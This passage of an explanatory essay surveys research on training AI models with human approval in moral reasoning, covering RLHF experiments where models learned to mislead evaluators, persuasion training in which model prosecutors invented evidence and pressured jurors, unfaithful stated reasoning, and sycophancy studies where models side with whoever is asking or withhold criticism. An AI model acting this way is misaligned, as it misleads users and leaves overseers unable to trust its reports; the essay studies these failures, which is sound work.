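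They then reran the version with the general reward, using full stories, a newer model and a requirement to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen while the reward rose. That didn't happen when they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, though the model learned little. So the missing stories caused much of the problem, but not all of it.

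The critique by Chandna and colleagues also has gaps. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the setup that produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, though its reward model also lacked the stories. They found truncated inputs in about a third of cases in the programming task, but would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how large the effect is in ordinary training.

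In a LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's side replies that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to mimic people who have no time to check a long article. That would be a reasonable design, but the original paper didn't mention it.

The original result is now weak evidence about how a well-funded company trains a model to answer questions about stories. But the critics' fix isn't available in ethics. They gave the reward model the story, which contained the answer, and no document contains the answer to what a hospital owes its surviving pigs. A judge of moral arguments is better off than a reward model without the story, because the judge can check whether the steps follow and may know the relevant facts. But on the deciding step, such as whether imposing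 risk creates a debt, the judge is in much the same position as that reward model.

Both teams could also detect the problem only because reading questions and programming problems have answer keys. If a company trained a system on ratings of moral advice and approval rose by six points, it would have no second measure to show that correctness hadn't changed, and it would reasonably report an improvement.

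### A model that judges its own moral arguments

In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind published *Consistency Is Not Validity*, which describes an experiment that trained directly on moral arguments. They started from the optimistic idea that if good judgment depends on good arguments, rewarding good arguments should improve judgment.

The dilemmas had to have no easy way out. A language model extracted 185 candidates from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translated each into logical statements describing the situation and two duties. A theorem-proving program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. The check shows only whether the duties conflict, not which is weightier.

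The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical frameworks: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. The model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, wrote eight answers to each of the resulting 780 prompts, always from within the assigned framework. The same model then judged the answers, comparing each pair in both orders, for a total of 56 comparisons per prompt. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training made the model more likely to produce the answers that won most often, with a penalty for answers longer than their competitors.

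The judge worked through 15 questions about the quality of an argument. Some are about logic, such as whether the premises give enough support, and others are about how the audience responds, such as whether it is persuaded and would accept the argument's framing. None of the questions is about whether the verdict is right, and it is hard to see how one could be.

On pairs of arguments written by people, the model agreed with human raters in 78.5% of the cases where it had a stable preference, and in 93.3% where the raters' preference was strong. When it judged its own answers, its overall preference followed its view of how well an argument dealt with objections and resolved the issue, and followed its view of the rhetoric least.

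Training mostly changed the way the model talked. Between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, the model's use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, though only a quarter of that increase remained after adjusting for answer length. It used words that give a reason or concede a point, such as "because" and "though", less often. Of the features the researchers tracked, "must" and "should" had the strongest link to reward. The shift went in the same direction under every framework, so the model was learning one style of delivering verdicts rather than a moral doctrine.

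The researchers then tested the trained model on three sets of questions it had not seen in training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reverses when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Moral sycophancy: sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

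The first row looks like a real gain, since a model that changes its verdict when the options are reordered isn't responding to the considerations. But a model that always gives the same wrong answer would also pass this test. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also reduced the reversal rate to 2.1% without any training, by putting four well-chosen examples in front of each question. That made the original model accept the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

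The second row uses advice requests that present the same conflict from each party's side. In almost half of these conflicts, the model still agreed with whichever party was asking, but its tone had become much firmer. Hedged or indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. A person who asked for advice in one of these conflicts would have seen a more decisive adviser and had no way of knowing that the other party would have got an equally decisive reply in their own favor.

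The researchers suggest an untested explanation for the growing acceptance of users' framing. A model rewarded for reaching verdicts needs a premise, and the easiest one to adopt is already in the question. This explanation would fit the committee member's case, since asking how to run the pig study responsibly assumes that someone should run it.

The experiment has considerable limits because it involved one model, with about four billion effective parameters, and the researchers trained each version only once. The margins of error therefore don't measure how much results would vary if the training were repeated. Two further versions, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, likewise produced steadier verdicts but no better judgment. The second recovered about two of the three points lost on fables, so part of that loss came from how the researchers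 applied the reward rather than from what they rewarded.

Because the model judged itself in every run, the experiment can't show whether an independent judge would have avoided the problem. No person rated the trained model's arguments, so they may not be more convincing to people. The framing figures are also uncertain. The trained models scored their own replies, and a larger model that rescored the same replies found that 54.3% accepted the framing before training and 58.6% after. Both sets of scores show a rise, but they differ widely on how common acceptance is. The fable test accepts only one moral per fable, although a fable can have more than one reasonable moral.

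The result is modest but discouraging for moral insight as defined earlier. The reward contained much of what people would list if asked what makes a moral argument good, yet optimizing for it made a small model's verdicts firmer but no better. The researchers warn that their method could produce persuasive rationalizations for a verdict fixed in advance, and they have not released the trained models.

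### Whether a better reward avoids the effect

Decent evidence suggests that training can improve correctness without making wrong answers more convincing, at least where someone can check the answers. Wen and colleagues also trained their models on the true reward, giving credit only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and wrong answers misled evaluators far less than after training on the imperfect reward. On the reading questions, the explanations became rather unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. In the selection model, this training raised q and left r unchanged. An adviser trained this way could be right more often and still be less popular than a more persuasive rival.

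Developers can penalize bad methods of persuasion even when nobody can score the conclusion. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tried this with small models that acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A larger model played a juror and rated how likely it was to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could recognize invented evidence.

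When the reward depended only on how far the juror's opinion moved, the prosecutors became much more persuasive. With a stubborn juror who started at a 10% chance of conviction, the smaller model's average shift rose from 49 to 86 percentage points. It also went from making things up about once per trial to more than six times. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror, and plain logical argument were all among the tactics most strongly linked to a shift. Because the reward was the same whichever tactic moved the juror, training could increase the use of any tactic that worked and was easy to find.

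Wei and colleagues compared several remedies:

- Telling the model which tactics were acceptable helped at first, but the effect wore off during training. The model's written reasoning sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden before its speech used it anyway.
- Training the model to recognize invented evidence made it almost perfect at doing so. It went on using about as many bad tactics as before.
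- Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each bad tactic worked best. It cut their number by 55–57%, and by 61–72% for models that had first learned from clean examples written by a stronger model.

The penalties limited the growth in the smaller model's persuasive effect to 27–31%, compared with about 75% without them. They also reduced threats and pressure more than they reduced distortions of the evidence, which is a weakness because a polished moral argument is more likely to distort than to threaten.

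There is also reason to discount these figures somewhat. The same model that imposed the penalties during training counted the bad tactics afterwards, so part of the apparent decline may come from tactics it fails to recognize. The model also played the juror, and people might respond differently.

A penalty removes only the kinds of pull that a checker can identify. In the second case of the selection model, suppose checks on facts and quotations cut the spread of r from 3 to 2. The winner's expected soundness would rise from 0.79 to 1.12, a useful gain, but 80% of its extra appeal would still come from pull. Some proposals, such as having two systems debate in front of a judge, are meant to expose more of the faults.

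## When the stated reasons do not produce the verdict

An argument can contain no invented facts or pressure tactics and still have played no part in how its author reached the conclusion. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades. Their findings matter here because people do not always reach moral judgments by reasoning, and a system that claims to reason about ethics better than people has to be compared with how people actually make those judgments.

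### Lawyers, judges and a trick with glue

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argues that people usually reach moral judgments quickly, without noticing any steps, and look for reasons afterwards. In his *social intuitionist model*, a situation triggers an intuition, which produces the judgment. The person then searches for arguments that support it and presents them to others. When these arguments persuade, they mostly do so by triggering new intuitions in the listener. Friends also influence each other just by having an opinion. Haidt compares the person giving reasons to a lawyer building a case, whereas older theories compared that person to a judge looking for the truth.

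Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way past a weak intuition, or imagine themselves in someone else's position and feel differently. He thinks this is rare, except perhaps among philosophers. Even professional philosophers' verdicts can shift with the order in which they read the cases, though. Haidt offers his model as a plausible account of how people judge and does not claim that they ought to judge this way.

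Haidt's best-known evidence comes from people's responses to a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, and they mention emotional harm, though the story rules it out. Eventually many say that they can't explain why it's wrong but just know it is, which Haidt calls *moral dumbfounding*.

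McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just wrong?* that for almost two decades, the evidence for dumbfounding came from one unpublished study of 30 people. In that study, the share who accepted the siblings' behavior rose only from 20% to 32% after an interviewer challenged their reasons.

The main criticism is that participants had a good reason for their verdict, because they didn't believe the story. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate from 0 to 100 how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and the average rating was about 25. They then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved of the siblings' behavior. Fifteen of the 21 at some point endorsed the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, yet none of the 21 believed that the act would have no bad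 consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume that nobody was harmed. Using stricter criteria, Royzman and colleagues put the rate of true dumbfounding at about zero.

McHugh and colleagues reply that those criteria wrongly excluded many dumbfounded people. In their own studies, about half of 42 Chinese students and half of 181 Indian participants chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" for at least one of four scenarios. For the sibling story alone, the figures were 17% and 18%. Royzman's students later took back the same kind of admission, so these figures may be somewhat too high. Dumbfounding probably happens, but much less often than the original study suggested.

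A language model almost never fails to produce an answer, so a closer parallel is a person who fluently defends a view they don't hold. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) produced this with a magic trick. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9, including one that governments ought to forbid large-scale surveillance of email as a means of fighting crime and terrorism. The statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed a new version underneath, which reversed the meaning of some statements but left the ratings unchanged. The experimenters then asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which now expressed the opposite of what they had marked.

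Participants caught 47% of the reversals, including those they claimed to have noticed only after the experimenters asked about them, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing what participants had originally marked. According to their unanimous judgments, 53% of participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original view. The raters also estimated each speaker's position from the explanation alone. Their estimates correlated at 0.59 with the ratings on unaltered answers and at 0.71 with the ratings on reversed answers that participants had accepted. Participants therefore argued about as convincingly for the reversed positions they accepted as for the positions they had marked themselves.

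Those explanations can't have been accurate reports of why the participants had marked the scale as they did. Participants may have defended the reversed answers partly because it is reasonable to trust a form you have just filled in, and someone who mildly opposes email surveillance probably knows some arguments for it. These reasons can't fully account for the result, because nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed even when participants had chosen 1 or 9.

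Hall and colleagues note that their result is also hard to reconcile with Haidt's account, because if gut feelings produce moral judgments, the reversed statement should have felt wrong. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that other researchers have replicated this *choice blindness* in a variety of areas. Researchers still disagree about how common rationalization is, and Stafford takes the skeptical side in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*.

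### Removing the fact and asking again

In research on AI, *faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict. The *counterfactual test* measures it by removing the fact that a stated reason rests on and checking whether the verdict changes. This is an experimental version of Schwitzgebel and Ellis's question of whether someone would have held the same conclusion without those reasons. The test is hard to run on a person, who remembers her first answer and wants to be consistent, but a model can answer a hundred versions of a question without remembering the others.

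Take the system's claim that the hospital owes the surviving pigs lifelong care because it put them at risk. To test that reason, we could describe a study in which the pigs face no risk, because the researchers only scan their hearts from outside the body. We could also change something that the argument never mentions and that shouldn't matter, such as what she thinks of the idea. Suppose we ask each version 100 times and get these invented results:

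| Version of the question | Replies that require lifelong care |
|---|---|
| Original | 92 |
| The pigs are only scanned and face no risk | 89 |
| Original, but she adds that retiring pigs seems sentimental to her | 38 |

Risk was supposed to create the debt, but removing the risk hardly changes the verdict. Her passing remark, which appears nowhere in the argument, changes the verdict in more than half of the replies. Given these results, it would be fair to call the talk of debts a rationalization and to say that the verdict mostly followed her wishes.

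Real results would be harder to interpret. If a verdict has several sufficient reasons, removing one won't change it. For example, the system may also think that hospitals shouldn't kill healthy animals at all. The original reply would still be unfaithful, since it presented the risk as decisive, but that would be much less worrying than flattery. Removing one fact also tends to change others. A pig that faces no risk, for example, probably suffers less.

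Passing the test doesn't prove faithfulness either. The verdict may change because the word "risk" tends to appear near talk of obligations in the system's training data, without the system applying any principle about debts. The test shows that the verdict depends on a fact, but not that the system used that fact in the way described in the argument.

Early experiments mostly applied the second half of the test, changing something that shouldn't matter. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and justified the choice with plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions for models trained to reason in writing before answering. The models often used a hint without mentioning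 it. Kasat and colleagues summarize this work as showing that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers.

Most of these questions were not moral ones. The Google DeepMind experiment on moral arguments wasn't designed to measure faithfulness, but its model's verdicts sometimes depended on the order of the options and often on who was telling the story. Neither is likely to appear as a reason in a respectable moral argument. The model was small, so larger ones may well do better.

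### Thirteen models on Kohlberg's scale

Kasat and colleagues looked for signs of rationalization in the arguments themselves. They used a scale by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people about dilemmas such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife. Kohlberg found six stages in how people reason about such cases and thought people move up through them as they mature. Someone at the bottom might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison. Someone in the middle might say that society can't function if people ignore the law, and someone at the top might say that a life matters more than property, no matter whose life it is. Kohlberg scored the reasoning rather than the decision, so a person could argue for or against the theft at any stage.

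Kasat and colleagues gave six dilemmas, including Heinz's, to 13 models, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. They asked directly, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned a stage to each of the more than 600 responses.

| Stage | What the reasons appeal to | Model responses | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
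| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Law and social order | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Rights and the social contract | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal ethical principles | 31% | 5% |

The two highest stages account for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% of people's. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average stage of 5.17. Kasat and colleagues call their explanation *moral ventriloquism*. They suggest that training on approval taught the models to talk like morally mature people without giving them the reasoning that such talk normally expresses.

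The high scores are believable, but the exact figures are not. The appendix's breakdown by model shows Stage 4 responses from only two models, at about 11% each, which would make up less than 2% of the total instead of the reported 10%. For the human figures, Kasat and colleagues cite the broader literature and the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. That experiment recorded only people's choices, so it can't show what stage they reason at. The models that did the scoring had also been trained on approval. Three of them gave similar average scores, from 5.35 to 5.47, but they may just share a bias toward responses that mention dignity and rights.

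It is much less clear that the high scores reflect empty rhetoric. A language model learns from text that adults wrote, including a great deal of moral philosophy, so there is no obvious reason why it should pass through the stages of childhood or end up where the average adult does. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists dispute whether Kohlberg's stages describe moral maturity at all. They also acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what training on approval rewards, which could make their argument circular. As a partial check, they report that a model tuned for programming, which should have had less training in moral language, scored lower than its general-purpose counterparts. But it averaged 5.33, higher than the 5.00 averaged by a general-purpose model of almost the same size from the same family.

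Kasat and colleagues also found that each model's stage barely changed from one dilemma to the next, and they conclude that the models weren't responding to the details of the problems. But their data on choices suggest otherwise, because the models almost always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas and almost always followed it in the one about a doctor telling the truth. A person who appeals to human dignity in every case but reaches different verdicts has a consistent style and may still be reasoning carefully about each case.

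Kasat and colleagues found that some models, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers consider more typical of Stages 3 and 4. They call this mismatch *moral decoupling*. It was weakest in the largest models trained for reasoning.

This would be good evidence of unfaithfulness if a model had argued for one option and chosen the other. However, one of the analyses equates principled choices with breaking the rule, and that is a poor guide. A doctor who tells a patient the truth out of respect for her autonomy follows a rule for a Stage 5 reason. Some of the apparent decoupling may therefore come from the way the researchers classified the choices. Across all the models, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.61. (This statistic runs from 0, for no association, to 1, for a perfect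 one.)

Even a perfect association between reasons and choices wouldn't show that the reasons produced the choices. For example, researchers found that people who think life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, and concluded that the belief led to the opposition. Haidt answers that people may oppose abortion first and adopt the belief to support their opposition. A skilled rationalizer always has reasons that match the verdict, so the models whose reasons best match their choices may be the most faithful ones, or only the best at rationalizing.

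Kasat and colleagues suggest a more direct test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the noblest-sounding answer is the wrong one. A model that had only learned the rhetoric should tend to give that answer. But the researchers would have to know which answer is wrong.

### Whether the origin of an argument matters

None of this shows that an argument is bad. An argument can be sound even if its author picked the conclusion by tossing a coin, and rejecting it because of where it came from is a textbook fallacy. On this view, the committee member should ignore how the system came to talk about debts and ask only whether the hospital owes the pigs anything.

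Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalizing is often useful. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct and social norms rather than from weighing beliefs and desires. When they explain such behavior afterwards, they make up the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational, and then often adopt them. Cushman calls the result a "useful fiction".

Suppose a woman always takes the longer road home at night. Asked why, she says the shorter one is dangerous. That isn't what moved her, because she was following a habit and hadn't thought about it. But she may have formed the habit after a few frightening walks she no longer remembers, so the shorter road may well be dangerous. Now that she has put this into words, she can warn a visitor or ask the town for street lights. Her rationalization has turned information stored in a habit into a belief she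 can reason with. Cushman calls such transfers between different kinds of mental process *representational exchange*.

In ethics, people who seek reflective equilibrium usually have an intuition about a case before they find a principle that fits it. If reasons found after reaching a verdict were worthless, most moral philosophy would be worthless too.

Cushman's defense is only as good as the process that shaped the verdict. If the woman avoids the road because people of another ethnic group live there, her explanation turns a prejudice into a false belief about safety. Habits and instincts that helped people survive or get along with their neighbors can also be poor guides to new questions, such as what a hospital owes a pig with an artificial valve.

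When an AI system constructs a principle to fit its verdicts, the principle's value depends on what those verdicts reflect. They partly reflect a large body of human writing about right and wrong, and a system that put the patterns in that writing into words might find a principle that nobody had stated before. That principle would be a rationalization in Cushman's sense, but it could still be a discovery. However, the verdicts also reflect what raters liked and what the user seems to want, and a principle constructed to fit verdicts shaped by those preferences will mostly reflect the preferences.

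The origin of an argument also matters as evidence when a reader can't fully check it herself. The committee member can check whether the conclusion about the pigs follows from the premises, but she isn't sure whether imposing risk creates a debt, so she gives some weight to a well-informed system's endorsement of that claim. As with readers' approval, this is evidence only if the system would have been less likely to endorse the conclusion had it been wrong. If the system follows her wishes and would endorse the conclusion either way, its endorsement shouldn't change her confidence, even though a system whose endorsement did depend on whether the conclusion was right might have produced the same text.

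How an argument was produced matters more in ethics than in mathematics, where a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. Moral arguments usually weigh considerations against each other, and a reader can't weigh one that the author has left out. The system compared the pigs to wounded soldiers without mentioning that soldiers serve under an agreement. The committee member could verify every sentence in its reply and still miss that omission. An adviser trying to find out what the hospital owes the pigs would have had a reason to look for such differences and report them, while one defending a verdict would have had a reason to leave them out.

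## How a system extends a person's values in the direction they want

A system that defends a fixed verdict may have taken it from the person asking. This can easily happen when she asks about her own values. The committee member might write that she cares about animals and patients, and ask what she would conclude about the pig study after a year of reading and thinking.

*Value extrapolation* is working out what someone would value if they had more information and reflected more. Ordinary advice often includes some of it, as when a friend says "you'd regret that". The anti-realist standard of soundness also involves it, because that standard depends on what a person would endorse on reflection. *Sycophantic extrapolation* is presenting the conclusion a person wants as the one their values imply on reflection.

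If a system predicts that a voter will enjoy a film, she can watch it and find out. She can't check a prediction of what she would think after a year of reflection, because she has to vote this week. Even if she took the year, the prediction might influence how she spent it. She can judge the prediction only by whether she likes it now, and she will probably like one that supports the view she already holds. In terms of the selection model, nobody can observe the prediction's soundness, and much of its rhetorical pull comes from her own wishes.

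### Two members of one committee

Suppose the committee member wants to approve the study and a colleague wants to reject it. Each describes their view to the same system and asks where reflection would lead.

The system tells her that she cares most about preventing suffering. It says that if she knew more about patients with failing heart valves, she would see that the study prevents far more suffering than it causes, and her discomfort about killing the animals would mature into a demand that they receive excellent care.

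The system tells him that his deepest concern is that the strong should not harm the weak for their own benefit. It says that if he knew more about what pigs understand and remember, he would see that no benefit to patients can replace the pigs' consent, and his sympathy for the patients would mature into support for research without animals.

Each reply connects the person's view to a respectable principle, adds some information and turns the main objection into a small amendment. Neither person is likely to feel flattered, because each had to concede something. Both are now more confident in their views and further apart.

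The two replies don't strictly contradict each other. If what is right for a person depends on that person's values, reflection could lead these two people in opposite directions. The replies are suspicious because neither principle favors the side it was used for. Pigs suffer too, so the system could have used her concern about suffering to predict that she would vote no. It could also have used his principle to support a yes, since patients with failing hearts are weak too.

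We could apply the counterfactual test here too, by keeping the description of her values, changing only the vote she hopes to justify, and seeing whether the prediction changes. We could also look at predictions for many users. If the system predicted that reflection would confirm the current view of 95 out of 100 people, that would imply that reflection hardly ever changes anyone's mind. This is hard to believe about contested moral questions, although nobody knows the right number.

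### The same arguments in a different order

Even an adviser with no wish to flatter would have trouble predicting what an idealized version of a person would value. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever that idealized version would value. This had been roughly Carlsmith's best guess about ethics, but he doubts that it picks out a single answer. Someone who learns the same facts, reads the same books and has the same experiences in a different order may end up with different values.

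Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her as well. Should the idealized version of her have read it? The conversion looks like brainwashing to her now but would look like insight after she read the novel. Her later approval can't settle the question, because successful brainwashing could also leave her grateful.

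A small invented model shows how the order of arguments can matter. It is based on an idea from social psychology, described in *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), that people tend to accommodate views fairly close to their own and reject more distant ones. The committee member's view is a point on a scale from 1 (reject the study) to 7 (approve it), and she starts at 4. When an argument supports a position within two points of her own, she moves halfway to that position. She ignores all other arguments. She hears four arguments, for positions 1, 2, 6 and 7.

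| Order of the arguments | Her position after each one |
|---|---|
| 6, 7, 2, 1 | 5, 6, 6, 6 |
| 2, 1, 6, 7 | 3, 2, 2, 2 |

The same arguments can leave her near approval or near rejection. Going through them again wouldn't help, because by then she is too far from the opposing arguments to take them seriously. Real people are less rigid, but any such tendency would let an adviser influence the outcome without saying anything false or leaving anything out. Someone who checked the system's facts, or checked that it had presented both sides, would find nothing wrong.

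Wording can have the same effect. In his more recent essay on AI and philosophy, Carlsmith therefore worries about systems that can predict which answer each wording will get. He expects advanced systems to become far better at predicting people's responses than parents are at predicting their children's or advertisers at predicting consumers'.

Carlsmith argues that having the system ask people how they want to be advised will often fail. The situation may be too complicated to explain, there may not be enough time, or the explanation may itself determine the answer. For example, the committee member might say yes if the system offered to build on her values, and also if it offered to challenge them. The two offers would lead to quite different advice, and the system would already be able to predict that she would accept either one.

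Reflection can still be useful. In the 2021 essay, Carlsmith allows that many ways of idealizing a person may agree on a good deal, and he doubts that many of his own idealized selves would devote themselves to maximizing helium. Where they disagree, he thinks, the person has to decide what to value and can't just defer to a hypothetical self. An honest adviser could tell the committee member that her idealized selves disagree about her case and that she has to decide. She would probably rate that reply lower than an assurance that reflection supports her.

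### Telling both sides that they are right

Researchers can't compare a model's prediction with a real year of reflection, but they have measured simpler kinds of flattery. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests for flattery in personal advice, in *Social Sycophancy*. They built it around the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of *face*, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A model is socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much.

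One study compared eight models' replies to 3,027 requests for advice with replies written by people. The models offered emotional reassurance in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for people, and used indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%. They accepted the user's framing in 90% of cases, compared with 60% for people.

Accepting the user's framing is the closest of these to sycophantic extrapolation. One user had fallen off a longboard several times, had nearly been hit by a car, and asked how to become more fearless. A human reply questioned the wish and called fear a good ally. GPT-4o offered strategies for becoming fearless, which helped with what the user wanted then, but it didn't ask whether he would still want it after thinking about the near miss.

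Reassurance and indirectness can also be ordinary kindness, and strangers who answer questions online may be blunter than a good friend. Cheng and colleagues don't treat the human replies as correct answers. They also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether they were at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every post used. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 42% of them, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. One writer had left bags of trash on a tree branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up.

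A model that disagrees with a Reddit forum may just have a different moral opinion, so a later version of ELEPHANT added a paired test. It takes a conflict in which readers judged the writer not at fault and retells it from the other party's side. The model sees each version separately and judges whether its narrator is "at fault" or "not at fault". If it answers "not at fault" both times, the pair counts as *moral sycophancy*. Both versions describe the same event, so differences between the two users' values don't justify the two verdicts.

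Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran 1,000 such pairs on recent versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They used both the programming interface that researchers normally use and the chat website that the public uses. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface and in 43.0% on the website, while ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on the website. The design can't show which hidden instructions or settings caused these differences. But a developer who tested only the programming interface could seriously misjudge how often its model flatters the public. Klem and Peters cite a review which found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on programming interfaces.

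Klem and Peters consider the paired test the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because favoring both users requires inconsistent judgments. This seems too strong, because a model that cleared everyone, whoever was asking, would score 100%. A model could consistently clear both users if it thought neither had done anything wrong, but the required verdicts leave it no room to explain this.

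The retelling can also change more than the speaker. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, the evening is "much-needed", an excuse the child's version doesn't contain. So some of the double acquittals are probably leniency, or a response to a different story. It would help to know how often each model blamed both parties.

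### The verdict on a stranger and the verdict on the user

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, compared each model with itself instead of using outside verdicts. They asked seven models to evaluate the narrator's actions in 200 posts from the same Reddit forum, using five different wordings and taking the majority verdict. They then sent each post again as an ordinary message, as if the user had written it.

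When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, its reply to the user often didn't convey this. The share of critical judgments that disappeared ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for a Llama model, with GPT-5 at 40.6%. Models rarely criticized a narrator they had cleared. The rate was 4.0% for Llama and zero for Claude, but Claude had cleared only 6% of the narrators, about 12 posts.

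In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as someone who had been a jerk in college, kept quiet about it, pushed the other jurors during deliberations and celebrated the 18-year sentence. A model asked to evaluate the narrator called this conduct highly unethical and a severe breach of duty. When the user was the juror, the model suggested that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When it was also told that the user had been feeling sad lately, it remarked on how the juror had kept cool.

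These figures probably overstate the flattery. The researchers asked for an evaluation in the first condition but not in the second, where the model received only the post. Many people would also keep their opinion to themselves if a friend told them a story without asking for a verdict. A better comparison would have the user ask directly whether they had been wrong.

The results on mood are harder to explain this way, because the researchers added information about the user's feelings without changing the request. On the Reddit conflicts, this raised Gemini's rate of sycophancy by a further 17 to 25 percentage points. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects across models. Often a model became noncommittal instead of endorsing what the user had done, which Li and colleagues call *evasive sycophancy*. This can still distort an extrapolation. If the juror went on to ask what their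 sense of justice implied about reporting other people's misconduct, the model would base its answer on the juror's self-image, which it had avoided questioning.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, another paper by Cheng and others, published in *Science* in 2026, examined the effects on users. As Klem and Peters summarize it, AI models affirmed users' actions 49–51% more often than people did. If flattery makes people less inclined to act for others' benefit, it could make them less willing to repair a quarrel, since someone who believes she was right has little reason to apologize. Dependence is a separate problem, because a company that judged its AI adviser by how often people came back would be rewarding flattery, even if it never asked anyone for a rating.

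### Yielding with nobody to please

Some apparent flattery may be a more general readiness to change position. Wang and Koch had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. For most of the models, they could see the probability of each answer. They then repeated each dilemma, reminded the model of its earlier answer, and added an argument for a different position. This design doesn't require a user who hopes for a particular answer.

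The models moved more readily toward nearby positions than distant ones. When the argument was for a position two points away, 70–80% of the probability that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max took from their original answer went to exactly that position. When the position was at least four points away, all the models became less confident in their original answer but put almost no probability on the new one. By a looser measure, the average shift covered 30–50% of the distance to nearby positions and only 7–24% to far ones.

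Wang and Koch had another model rate the arguments for persuasiveness and clarity, and adjusting for these ratings changed the effect of distance only slightly, so worse arguments for more distant positions probably don't explain most of it. The effect also seems specific to moral questions. On 17 factual questions, distance made no reliable difference for three of the four models tested, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not change its answers at all.

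The models were also generally more influenced by a position when the researchers presented it as the model's own earlier answer. In simulated group discussions, the more capable models resisted a majority but gave in to a unanimous group.

This matters for extrapolation because a refined version of the user's view usually differs only slightly from what the model would otherwise have concluded. A model that gives way most easily to small changes could move far in the user's direction over a long conversation, especially if it then treats each concession as its own earlier answer. The experiments included no long conversations with a single user, so they didn't test this.

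Wang and Koch hope their approach will help separate healthy revision from capitulation. But distance alone can't do that, because whether someone should move at all toward a nearby position depends on whether the argument for it is good.

### Where sycophancy arises in training

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues that both people and the models trained on their preferences often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that preference datasets reward social sycophancy.

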